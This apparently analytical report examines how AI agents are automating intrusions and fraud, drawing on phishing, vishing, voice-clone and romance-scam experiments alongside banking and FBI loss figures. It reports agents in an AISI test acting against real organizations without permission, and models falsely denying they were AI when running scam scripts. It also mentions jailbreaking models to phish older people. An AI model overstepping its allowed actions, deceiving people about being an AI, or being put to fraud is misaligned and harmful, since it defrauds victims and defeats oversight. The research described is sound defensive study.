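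Much of the evidence comes from security companies, which sell protection against the threat they describe. In CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), a CrowdStrike analyst estimates that dozens of groups increasingly leave decisions to agents. The NCSC and CISA don't sell such products and have seen incidents themselves, so their agreement about the direction of the trend is more convincing than any vendor's number.

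A few agents attack real systems without a criminal directing them. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs of one test, agents with internet access had acted against real people and organizations without permission. It found no resulting harm and disabled internet access for such tests. Such incidents are probably rare compared with criminal attacks, but a victim could hardly distinguish the two from its logs.

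### How close this comes to background traffic

To count as background traffic, attacks must cost almost nothing per additional target, reach ordinary targets whatever their value, and continue when any one operator stops. The autumn attacks meet the third condition best. The developer of ARTEX withdrew it on October 8, yet 7,596 of the 8,427 control panels, about 90%, first appeared after that date. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition were still available in November. Criminals and several governments' hackers use the tool, other frameworks could replace it, and many of the models can be downloaded, so no single arrest or shutdown would stop all the attacks.

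But the rise is only a few months old, so it could still be temporary, like many surges in port scanning. The panels also show only that people kept installing ARTEX, not that they kept attacking.

Running a cheap open-weight model against one more network costs from a dollar to a few tens of dollars, which is little for an extortionist but thousands of times the price of a scan. The operator's time adds to that. If someone spends 15 minutes choosing a target, setting the goal and reviewing the results, at $50 an hour, that labor costs $12.50. This is about ten times the model cost of the $1.19 run, and it will not fall when models get cheaper.

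The amount of this time that attackers still spend therefore matters more than the next cut in model prices. The Hacker News notes that people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs in the campaigns documented so far. CrowdStrike's analyst described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which a person named the target and asked the agent to find a way in. The agent found one in 90 minutes without being told how. The operator may have needed only minutes.

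The choice of targets is the weakest evidence that agent intrusions are already background traffic. Attackers picked foreign ministries and banks for their value long before AI agents existed. Other targets look more ordinary. The AI-assisted adversary described by GreyNoise reached an American high school, and the agents in the ConnectWise attack tried accounts that apparently had little in common except their supplier. These cases show that agents can reach ordinary targets, but they don't show that such targets can expect constant attempts.

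Honeypots would give a clearer answer, but OffSeq's honeypots recorded mostly automated searching. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports 290,887 interactions in 84 days with honeypots that imitated unprotected servers running language models. Most of that traffic was also automated searching. Neither study gives a rate of attacks by AI agents on ordinary honeypots. If such attacks became steady and came from many sources, the value test would be much easier to settle.

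On this evidence, AI agents can now find weaknesses and break in with very little human work, at least against weakly protected systems. People still choose most of the targets, though perhaps only because attackers prefer to. Software could list every company in a country at almost no cost, but an attacker would have little reason to use that list without a way to make money from what the agents obtain.

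### New automation, old weaknesses

Officials emphasize different things about these events. The FBI sees a "broader shift toward SI-driven, largely automated cyberattacks". The NCSC stresses that the attackers exploit no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. CISA likewise finds the same techniques and vulnerabilities as before.

Both descriptions can be true, because automation helps people find more weaknesses, even if it creates none. The NCSC warns that agents can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Old weaknesses are now more dangerous for small firms that relied on being overlooked.

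But the NCSC's point limits how far the attacks can grow. If agents find only familiar weaknesses, each one an owner fixes stays fixed, and repeated attempts will increasingly fail, as they did with port scanning. However, CISA reports that the frameworks increase both the variety of attack paths attackers try and the number of organizations they target. A defender who has closed the most common path can no longer assume the next attempt will use it.

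Zero Energy is the strongest reason to doubt that agents will keep to known weaknesses. AISI had not planted a way in. It describes the two OpenAI models as carrying out "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The NCSC reported nothing that advanced in November. The attackers it describes mostly use cheaper and weaker models, so the difference may last only until downloadable models catch up. Intrusions that use unknown weaknesses are also harder to notice and explain, so they would be among the last to appear in official reports.

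## The abilities that would automate social engineering

AI agents can now break into weakly protected computers with little human help, but deceiving a person takes different work. A scammer has to research the target, write a convincing first message, keep up a conversation that may last weeks, perhaps speak on the phone or appear on video, and give up on people who will never pay. A large operation does all this under many false identities at once. Software has sent the first message for decades, so further automation depends on how much of the other work agents can do and how much it costs.

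### How scam companies divide the work

The most detailed account of this labor is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The compounds run romance-baiting scams, in which a stranger befriends or courts a victim by text message, then steers their savings into a fake investment platform.

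Low-level workers send the opening messages and sort the people who reply. They then chat with the promising ones every day for weeks or months. Once a victim trusts them, they hand the conversation to a senior colleague, who gets the money. In one company division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% did the messaging and chatting. The other 13% handled the final stage, management, money laundering and technical systems.

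Much of the chatting follows a script. Survivors described playbooks with dialogues to copy and paste, and managers could train people with no experience. Language models suit such work, and the gangs already use them. From late 2024 onward, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish their wording and draft replies. But a worker still copied each reply into the chat, and the researchers heard of no scam that ran from start to finish without people. Insiders said this was mainly because forced labor was still cheaper than paying a provider for each use of a model.

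### Researching a target and writing the first message

Researchers have tested the opening of a scam far more than the rest. In *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) had models use Wikipedia pages to write personalized messages for more than 600 British members of Parliament. Each message cost a fraction of a cent. Hazell sent none of them, so the study didn't measure how well they would work. Hazell also made an early version of the argument that cheaper personalization makes a wider group worth attacking.

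The first models to write such emails did it less well than experts. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent 112 people at a university a fake Starbucks offer. GPT-4's version got more clicks than an ordinary phishing email but far fewer than one experts designed by hand.

A year later the difference seemed to have gone. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) gave an agent each participant's university and field of study and let it search the web. Its profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of participants and described the wrong person for 4%. Its emails got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same share as the experts' emails. The agent researched each person and wrote the email for about four cents. The same work took the researchers about 34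 minutes per person when they did it by hand for four people.

This comparison favored the agent, which wrote a new email for each person, while the experts wrote one email for all 25 people in their group. The groups were also so small that a result of 54% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

The largest test had more mixed results. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran an experiment on 7,741 employees of a German university. Their software searched the web for the owner of each email address and found public information about just over half of the staff. Small open-weight models then wrote personalized emails to 3,310 of these people. For each of another 100, a senior researcher with phishing experience spent five minutes on research and two on writing. Everyone else received a generic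 email.

Older people lose a great deal of money to online fraud. In a separate test, described in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organizations in California, and 12 people clicked. The test included no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written emails can fool older people but not whether they do so better than human-written ones.

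| Experiment | Participants | Clicked on generic emails | Clicked on AI's targeted emails | Clicked on experts' targeted emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 people at a university | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 people at universities | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Heiding and Lermen, 2025 | 108 older people | not tested | 11% | not tested |
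| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 university employees | 3.7% and 4.1% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The rows are hard to compare. The German employees knew that phishing training was coming, while the participants in 2024 expected marketing emails. The older volunteers received up to three emails each, and the 11% includes anyone who clicked at least once. Within the German experiment, though, a person who had seven minutes did more than twice as well as the models.

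Personalization probably raised the click rate by less than the near tripling that Czybik and colleagues report. All the personalized emails went to staff with public information about them, while most of the generic ones went to staff without any, and the two groups behave differently. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who had public information, and their subgroup figures imply that about 6% of those people clicked. Personalization somewhat less than doubled that rate.

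More information about a target did not help either. Among the third of recipients with the longest profiles, only 6.3% clicked on a personal email, compared with more than 12% of the others. People with a long public record may get more unsolicited email and treat it with more care. The models also tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the concrete details that make a message feel personal. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also suggests that such details matter, because its participants rated AI-written emails as less suspicious the more personal they were, although ratings are weaker evidence than clicks.

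The models' German emails cost less than three cents each, or about 30 cents per click. Seven minutes of an expert's time at $50 an hour costs $5.83, or about $24 per click at a 24% click rate. The models were less than half as persuasive but about 80 times cheaper per click. They were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the researchers expect more capable models to do better.

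### From a click to a payment

Some attacks need only a click or a password, and a cheap, convincing email is nearly all the persuasion they require. For these attacks, personalization may matter less than the click rates suggest. The generic emails at the German university got 144 clicks, so an attacker who needed only one way into the network would have found it without any research. Personalization matters more against a firm with ten employees, where a generic email may well get no clicks.

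To make money from fraud, an attacker needs the victim to do more than click a link. In the Storm spam campaign, only about 1 in 375 people who followed the link tried to buy something. None of the phishing experiments above took any money, because no ethics board would allow it. Heiding and colleagues estimated in 2024 that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, but the estimate depends on the chance that a click leads to income, which their experiment did not measure.

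Better first messages also don't give a fraudster more time to answer replies by hand, which is the limit described at the start. If personal emails double the replies, the fraudster can answer the more promising half and earn somewhat more, but still can't correspond with more people than before. If an agent handles the replies instead, even a crude mailing is enough, because the agent can answer everyone who writes back.

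The ability to hold a long conversation that adapts to the victim, without paying a person to conduct it, would therefore change social engineering most. It replaces the work that most of the 300 staff in Myanmar did. The ability to write messages mainly improves a step that was already cheap.

### Keeping up a conversation

Gressel and colleagues tested this ability directly. For seven days, 22 people chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human. One was a person, and the other was an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) and GPT-4o (2024). The human partners worked at a university and had six hours of training. Both partners followed a platonic version of the plan scammers use to build trust. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

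Participants reported trusting the agent more than the human partner, and 46% installed the app it recommended, compared with 18% for the human. They sent the agent 70 to 80% of their messages. Some described it as an unusually good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". The agent made obvious mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself twice, but people accepted ordinary human excuses for them. Nearly all of the few participants who doubted the agent decided it was human. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants could say which.

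The comparison is stronger because the same people judged both partners and did not know that an AI was involved. But with 22 participants, the difference in installations is only about six people. Part of that difference may come from the apps, since the agent recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app. The human partners were also chatting as part of their normal jobs. A worker in a compound, who has months of practice and faces violence for missing a quota, might have done much better than these partners.

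The participants had also agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent can keep the interest of a stranger who is free to stop replying, and none about whether it can keep a story consistent for three months. Installing a free app is also much less risky than sending someone your savings. The trial does support the narrower claim that, in early 2025, a model could already keep up a week of friendly conversation about as well as lightly trained people, and perhaps better. This matters for costs because scam companies do most of their hiring for conversations of that kind.

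Cost may explain why the gangs still used people, since the insiders said workers were slightly cheaper than a model. Some invented numbers show how close the costs may have been. Suppose a conversation takes 50 replies a day for 30 days, and the model processes 5,000 tokens of instructions and earlier messages before each reply. That makes 7.5 million tokens, or $22.50 at a price of $3 per million. A coerced worker who costs the gang $600 a month and keeps up 30 conversations at a time costs $20 per conversation.

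That advantage would not last. If the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the model's cost drops to $2.25 within 12 to 17 months, which would barely cover food for a gang's workers. The interviews ended in 2025, so the barrier that insiders described may already be gone. Gangs might still be slow to switch, because they have buildings, managers and a method that makes money. But they would also have a reason to switch, because software is easier to move than a compound that police can raid.

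### Speaking in another person's voice or face

Phone calls have been harder to automate than email because a caller has to answer at once. Two studies in 2024 showed that software could do it. Fang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, found that voice agents could carry out the actions that common scams require. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested a voice agent on people. ("Vishing" is phishing by phone.)

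The 240 participants, who did not know that the callers were automated, played the secretary of an invented company and took three calls. In one call, the agent tried to get a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number, all of them fictitious. It succeeded with 52% of participants. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how strongly the researchers had warned the participants. At either end of that range, each call cost a little under 40 cents.

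A call therefore costs more than ten times as much as a personal email, but during a call the agent can answer objections and complete within minutes an attack that an email only begins. The 52% is probably higher than it would be in real attacks, because participants had signed up to answer the phone and were giving away made-up secrets that weren't their own. The experiment also had no human callers, so it can't show whether the agent did better or worse than a person would have.

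Those calls used stock voices, but imitating a particular person is now cheap too. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested clones of 220 people's voices, made with a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. When listeners heard a real recording followed by a clone of the same voice, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. They rarely made that mistake with two different people whose voices were similar.

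A second group, which knew that some clips were fake, correctly identified AI voices 61% of the time and real ones 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most clips lasted only a few seconds, and the listeners had never met the speakers. A mother may be better at recognizing a fake of her son's voice, though perhaps not when the voice is pleading for help. Longer clips were easier to identify as fake, so longer calls are riskier for scammers.

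Scam scripts do not seem to make synthetic voices easier to spot. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of 16 scam calls, eight read by actors and eight by software. Listeners correctly identified whether the voice was human or synthetic 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

*You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) recorded the answers, eye movements and brain activity of 24 people while they watched real and manipulated videos. None of these measures reliably distinguished the real videos from the fakes. Almost all the participants had heard of deepfakes and felt confident they could detect them.

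These were recordings, and a scammer on a live call has to react. Gangs have a simpler solution, according to the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed. Workers routinely make video calls with a swapped face, just long enough to prove that the person in the photographs exists. Face swapping lets one worker play many characters, but it still requires a person behind the face, as did the fake meeting that cost Arup US$26 million. Only an agent that does the talking removes the worker, and the phone experiment is the only one of these studies in which an agent talked people into giving something up aloud.

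### Sorting victims and running many identities

Scammers spend much of the early conversation finding out whether a person is worth pursuing. A survivor of one compound told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to learn a target's age, job, city, family background and investment experience within the first few conversations. The scam team then decided whether to continue, and workers dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept raising doubts.

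A language model can certainly collect such facts, but it is less clear how well it would choose whom to target. In the phone experiment, the agent judged when a person would not cooperate and ended the call. In the WhatsApp trial, a model judged whether a participant who had gone quiet might welcome another message. These judgments were about whether someone wants to talk, and neither study tested whether a model can tell who has savings and would hand them over.

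Scammers also have less need to sort their targets as conversation gets cheaper, for the same reason that they have less use for absurd stories about princes. In the example above, a month of talking to someone who never pays costs $20 with a coerced worker but only $2.25 with a model. A gang using agents could therefore keep talking to nearly everyone.

That makes it a target for people who deliberately waste its time. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) proposes a countermeasure that makes automated scam systems use up tokens. If decoys could raise the cost of a conversation from $2 back to $20, the gang would again have to sort its contacts carefully, and it would also have to tell real people from decoys.

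Software can easily run many identities. Figueiredo and colleagues built their phone system to run several callers in parallel, each with its own number. A minority of the insiders described early trials in the compounds in which one worker supervised a model's replies to several victims at once.

The cost of false accounts is a harder limit on automated social engineering than the model's abilities. Social media profiles for scams often rely on identity documents that cost $70 to $100. Suppose a platform closes an $85 profile after a scammer has used it to approach 100 people. The identity then costs 85 cents per person, nearly 30 times as much as a personal email. Better models would lower this cost only if they helped the profile stay open longer. Platforms can therefore make mass approaches expensive by closing false accounts quickly, however cheap the conversations become.

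### The work that people still do

Throughout the interviews, insiders said that senior specialists handled the final stage, in which the victim sends money. This stage is short, but a mistake can waste the weeks of work before it. The specialist has to notice hesitation, improvise when the victim resists, and keep up the appearance of a working investment platform. Gressel and colleagues expect humans to keep handling this stage even if agents take over the rest.

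That forecast depends on what gangs prefer, and nobody can ethically test it by scamming real people. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) avoids the problem by having models play both the scammer and the victim in an advance-fee scam on an online marketplace. This can show whether a model will carry a scam through to the request for payment, but not whether a real person would send the money.

If people still handle the final stage, automation can increase the number of victims only so much. With agents doing all the chatting, about 40 of the 300 jobs in the Myanmar division would remain. Even if the company retrained everyone for those jobs, the limit for the same workforce would be about eight times as many victims. It may be somewhat higher, because some of the 40 now manage the chat workers and would have less to do. The number of victims would still depend on the number of skilled people,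 so the scam would remain a tailored attack.

However, gangs might not insist on a specialist for every victim. A specialist's time is a small expense when the victim has $100,000, and a clumsy agent could lose the gang that money. But when the victim has only $300, a specialist may cost more than the scam brings in, while a failed attempt by an agent costs almost nothing. If agents start to finish scams on their own, they will probably start with these small sums, which could be profitable even with a poor success rate. Romance scams would then reach the ordinary people whom workers now drop early.

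### Whether suspicion keeps up with volume

People who receive more scams may become harder to fool. The best measurement of this is the phone experiment, in which Figueiredo and colleagues varied how explicitly they warned four groups of 60 people. The share who gave up the information fell from 77% in the group with no warning to 33% in the group that had heard criminals were already phoning the company's employees.

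Warnings cut the success rate by more than half, from 77% to 33%, but the number of calls could grow by much more than that. If cheap agents make ten times as many calls, the number of victims still rises more than fourfold. It would fall only if the success rate dropped to less than a tenth of its original level. The cost of each success rose from $0.50 to $1.16, which would hardly deter anyone who can sell a working password for a few dollars.

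People also seem to learn to recognize particular tricks rather than deception in general. At the German university, 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients, respectively, clicked on two password-reset emails in 2024 training campaigns, and 4.1% clicked on a similar email in the later experiment. Czybik and colleagues think employees may have learned to recognize the type, though holidays and unused accounts could also explain the drop. After the same warning, the same staff clicked on personal emails more than twice as often as on the password-reset email. An agent that writes a different message to each person gives its targets fewer chances to recognize a pattern.

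Listening more closely does not help much either. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make listeners any better at identifying them. Asking the caller whether it is an AI is no more reliable. Gressel and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the instructions from the researchers' own chat agent, then repeatedly asked each model whether it was an AI. The models denied it every time.

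People who hang up on every voice that sounds slightly wrong will also sometimes hang up on genuine callers, such as their bank. In the test with scam-call openings, most listeners mistook five of the eight human recordings for AI.

Of the 116 participants who did not give the phone agent the company's secrets, about 60 refused outright and 48 put the request off, for instance by suggesting an email to the company's general address or a transfer to a colleague. Those 48 did not have to work out whether the voice was real, so a better imitation would probably not have changed the outcome.

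Suspicion may have its greatest effect before a conversation begins, which these experiments did not test because their participants had agreed to take the calls or to chat every day. Outside a study, people can ignore messages and calls from strangers, and more of them probably will as automated approaches multiply. However skilled an agent is at conversation, it can't manipulate someone who never answers. But doctors' offices, delivery drivers and new customers also call from unknown numbers, so many people and most businesses cannot stop answering strangers altogether.

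## Getting the money out: what limits automated fraud, and what the loss figures show

After an agent wins a stranger's trust or breaks into a bank account, its operator still has to get the money into an account they control and then move it somewhere the bank can't recover it. Cheaper language models do not automatically make this cheaper, because it depends on bank accounts and the people who hold them.

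### Why stolen passwords sell for so little

Stolen bank passwords sell for a tiny part of the balances they unlock. Herley mentions asking prices of less than a penny per dollar in the account, so the password to an account holding $10,000 might sell for less than $100. Buyers pay so little because getting a password is easier than finding money mules to pass the stolen funds on, since each mule lasts for only one or two transfers.

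Some mules don't know they are helping a thief. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes an elderly Missouri homebuyer who received payment instructions that seemed to come from a title company. They directed more than $1.3 million to an account whose owner was the victim of a different scam. Fraudsters had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI got the account frozen in March 2025. In April, a city government in Oregon was similarly deceived into wiring over $6 million to the same account. The earlier freeze had alerted the receiving bank, which questioned the transfer, and the Oregon bank was then able to recall it.

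### Where the queue forms

In a hypothetical example, a gang's staff persuade 100 people a month to send money, and its 50 receiving accounts can each take two transfers. If agents persuaded a hundred times as many people but the number of accounts only doubled, the gang would persuade 10,000 people but could receive only 200 transfers.

| Per month | With staff | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| People persuaded to pay | 100 | 10,000 |
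| Receiving accounts | 50 | 100 |
| Transfers the accounts can take | 100 | 200 |
| People who lose money | 100 | 200 |
| People persuaded but with nowhere to send money | 0 | 9,800 |

Victims queue after they have been persuaded but before they have paid. The queue would grow by 9,800 people every month if they all waited, but someone who is ready to pay on Monday may have talked to a relative and changed their mind by Friday.

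A gang in this position would target the richest victims first. Suppose 2 in every 100 people can pay $20,000 and the rest can pay $500. With staff, the gang takes $89,000 a month from 100 victims. With agents, it can use all 200 transfers on people who can pay $20,000 and take $4 million, which is 45 times as much from twice as many victims. If banks let a new account receive no more than $1,000 per transfer, the gang's income would grow only about fourfold, from $51,000 to $200,000. Unless banks also limit transfer amounts, a shortage of accounts therefore protects people with little money much better than it limits the total stolen.

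The shortage also makes each mule more valuable. When staff did the persuading, a 51st account would have gone unused. With thousands of people waiting to send $500, one more account brings in $1,000, so the gang can offer a mule much more than before. An agent that can persuade people to send money may also be able to persuade others to receive it, as someone did with the account owner in the Missouri case.

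Some evidence suggests that mules are scarce. At nine UK financial institutions, scam attempts rose by 62% in 2025 but reported mule activity rose by only 16%, according to a foreword to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body. The figures come from BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, and they exclude any mules that banks failed to notice.

Other UK figures suggest that mules are less scarce than Herley implies. *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* (Tennant) gives 248,070 cases in 2025 of criminals tricking people into making a payment. At two transfers per account, those cases would have needed about 124,000 receiving accounts. UK Finance's intelligence unit recorded 12,438 disrupted mules that year, about a tenth as many. Either banks miss most mules, or accounts last much longer than two transfers, or much of the money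 goes abroad or into cryptocurrency.

### When three banks handled nearly all the payments

Criminals who sold goods through spam once depended on a much narrower group of financial helpers. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed spam from the email to the delivery of the product. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010, visited the advertised sites, and made more than 100 purchases of pills, replica goods and software. The purchases revealed which bank received the money for each seller.

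The researchers received payment details for 76 purchases, which involved only 13 banks. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for over 95% of the goods when the researchers weighted sellers by how much spam advertised them.

The researchers compared how easily spammers could replace each part of their business. A new web address cost less than a dollar in bulk, and thousands of companies could host the site. A new merchant account, which a seller needs to accept cards, took days or weeks, and the researchers found no provider that would open one in under five days, even through a middleman. Few banks would knowingly handle such risky payments. Visa and Mastercard, the only card networks with enough Western customers, could fine or expel the banks. Pressure on a few banks could therefore have hurt almost every spammer at once, while blocking emails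 or closing websites mostly caused them small, repeated expenses.

The effect might not have lasted. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that spammers had recovered surprisingly well from earlier setbacks. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for another four months and found that many sellers still used the same bank, but many others had switched.

When fraudsters use mules, there is no such obvious target, because the accounts belong to ordinary people at many banks. A fraudster may also need an account for only an afternoon, whereas a pill seller who wanted repeat customers had to keep card payments working for months.

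### What loosens the limit

When victims make the payment themselves, the fraudster avoids several obstacles. The bank sees its real customer on the usual device with the right password, so checks designed to catch an intruder find nothing. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, UK financial firms stopped £810.5 million of payments that customers had not authorized, or 70% of the total attempted. Deceived customers may also take a long time to complain. The buyer of a nonexistent sofa waits for delivery, and an investor may watch fake profits grow for months. Until someone complains, the receiving account can stay open and take more payments.

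Cryptocurrency removes the need for a separate mule for each victim. Software can create as many receiving addresses as a gang wants, and no bank can reverse the payments. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2025, or 54%. Most victims still have to turn ordinary money into cryptocurrency first, which gives a bank, an exchange or the operator of a cryptocurrency kiosk a chance to stop the payment. The gang also has to turn large sums back into spendable money, but it can do this in bulk, so the work no longer grows with every victim.

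Scams that collect cash or precious metals lack such a shortcut, because the gang has to send a courier to each victim. That gives it good reason to ignore people with only $500. The FBI received about 725 complaints about these courier scams, with losses averaging roughly $430,000.

Thieves still need an account to receive instant payments, but there is less time to recover the money. Instant payments also suit small thefts. Open Banking (2026), the UK body for services that start payments directly from a customer's account, reports that the average fraud on such payments fell to £676 in the first quarter of 2026, while cases became more frequent.

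Automated account opening would loosen the limit most for ordinary bank transfers, because a gang could then create receiving accounts almost as easily as cryptocurrency addresses. The foreword to UK Finance's report says criminals already use deepfakes and invented identities to get past identity checks, but gives no success rate. Some gangs do have many accounts, however they get them. The FBI says a single takeover of a victim's account can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts at several banks.

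British fraud records suggest the same. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that firms filed over 220,000 cases in a national fraud database between January and June 2026, the most for any first half-year, and that account takeovers and identity fraud drove the rise. *Cifas analysis shows UK needs better detection for record identity fraud* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a sharp increase in money mules in the same data.

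By contrast, Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026) shows that UK card losses from identity fraud fell by 12% in 2025, to £54 million. This fall is compatible with a growing supply of accounts opened under false names only to receive stolen money, because such accounts cause no card losses.

### Name checks, delays and refunds

When a customer sets up a payment, a payee-name check compares the name they typed with the name on the receiving account and warns them if the two differ. This might have prevented the Missouri homebuyer's loss, because the account did not belong to the title company. It offers little protection to people who mean to pay a stranger, such as an online marketplace seller, or who have heard a plausible excuse for the different name.

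The changes in UK losses in 2025 are consistent with name checks working. Losses to false invoices, fake chief executives and other impersonation fell to record lows, while losses to purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. But UK Finance attributes the fall to fraud prevention and customer education in general, so name checks may explain only part of it.

Delaying a payment gives the customer or the bank time to discover the fraud before the money moves on, and recovering the money can depend heavily on this. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to freeze $1.16 billion in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million, or 58%. In one case, homebuyers had wired over $449,000 to a criminal posing as their attorneys, and the full amount was still in the receiving account when the FBI contacted the bank.

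These freezes take a lot of human work, and the average case involved almost $300,000. The 3,900 cases were about 0.4% of the complaints the FBI received. Agents that stole $300 at a time would produce far more cases than a team doing this work could handle, so only automatic delays could protect most of those victims.

A payment delay also works only if the victim learns of the fraud before the delay ends. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them were unaware of the fraud. Holding their payments for a day or two would have changed little unless somebody told them about it. The FBI estimates that its warnings saved $226 million, or about $60,000 per person contacted.

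The UK has gone further by making banks repay deceived customers. Since October 2024, eligible individuals, very small businesses and charities can recover up to £85,000 per claim when a fraudster tricks them into making a domestic bank transfer. The fraudster usually still keeps the money, but the rule can reduce fraud. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so the receiving bank has a financial reason to find and close mule accounts.

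An independent evaluation found that the Payment Systems Regulator's (PSR) reimbursement rule produced net benefits in its first year. Fraud fell by £73 million, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). Banks refunded 88% of the losses the rule covered that year.

Much fraud still falls outside the rule. UK Finance (2026) reports that banks repaid deceived customers £354.3 million in 2025, or 61% of the £576.4 million lost to such fraud. If that was about 88% of the losses the rule covered, those losses were at most about £400 million, which leaves at least £170 million outside it. The consumer group Which? points to sharp increases in fraud through transfers within the same bank and transfers abroad, neither of which the rule covers. Criminals may have moved to those routes to avoid the stricter checks, in which case part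 of the £73 million reduction was fraud that moved elsewhere.

### Do losses look like mass automation?

If agents made small thefts worthwhile, we should see many more cases and a lower average loss. The FBI's figures show the rise in cases but not the fall in average loss. The averages below are reported losses divided by the number of complaints.

| Type of fraud | Complaints in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Average loss, 2023 | Average loss, 2024 | Average loss, 2025 |
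|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | +52% | $115,000 | $137,000 | $119,000 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | +16% | $137,000 | $129,000 | $123,000 |
| Romance and similar | 23,159 | +29% | $37,000 | $38,000 | $40,000 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | +87% | $28,000 | $23,000 | $25,000 |
| Employment | 24,688 | +23% | $4,500 | $13,000 | $15,000 |
| Advance-fee | 7,762 | +9% | $17,000 | $14,000 | $20,000 |

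Complaints rose in all six categories in 2025, but average losses fell in only two. Investment fraud fits the prediction best, since complaints grew by half and the average loss fell by 14%, though it was still slightly higher than in 2023. Among people aged 60 and over, losses from all internet crime grew by 59% and complaints by only 37%, so their average loss rose.

Software has automated phishing longer than any other type of fraud, yet complaints about it have fallen. The FBI received 191,561 complaints about phishing and similar deception in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2024 and far fewer than the 298,878 in 2023.

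UK figures for payments by deceived customers show that the number of cases rose while the average loss barely changed. LBC (2025) reports losses of £257.5 million in the first half of 2025, with an average of £2,325 per case, which implies about 111,000 cases. Subtracting the first-half losses and cases from the full-year totals gives the second-half figures.

| Period | Cases | Losses | Average loss |
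|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | about 111,000 | £257.5 million | £2,325 |
| July to December 2025 | about 137,000 | £319 million | £2,320 |
| January to June 2026 | 138,345 | £316 million | £2,284 |

Business Quarter reports that cases rose by 25% and losses by 22% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. But almost all of this growth had happened by the end of 2025. Cases in the first half of 2026 were less than 1% higher than in the previous six months, and losses were slightly lower. Fraud can vary with the season and UK Finance sometimes revises its figures, so the leveling off may not last.

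One UK category, advance-fee fraud, does look like early automation. Cases more than doubled in the year to the first half of 2026 while losses grew by 73%, so the average loss per case fell by at least 13%. These scams require long correspondence, which agents could take over. But in the US, complaints about them hardly grew in 2025 and the average loss rose by 40%, so the UK change may have a local cause.

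Payments that customers did not authorize, including most card fraud, make up most UK fraud cases. They briefly followed the predicted pattern, which then reversed. UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) shows that in the first half of 2025, cases of all payment fraud rose by 17% while losses rose by 3%. A year later, unauthorized cases had fallen by 17% and their losses by 2%, so the average loss had risen by about 18%.

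Average losses are also hard to interpret, because automation can raise or lower them. It reduces the cost of each conversation, so gangs also steal from people with little money, which lowers the average. But a shortage of receiving accounts leads gangs to favor rich victims, as in the example above, which raises the average. A steady average could mean that nothing has changed or that both effects are growing. The share of thefts below a few hundred dollars would be a better indicator, because it would rise if agents were reaching people whom gangs used to ignore.

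The figures are also too old to show the effects of the latest tools. The FBI data end in December 2025 and the UK data in June 2026, before the rise in attacks using AI agents that officials reported in the autumn.

### Missing victims and AI's share

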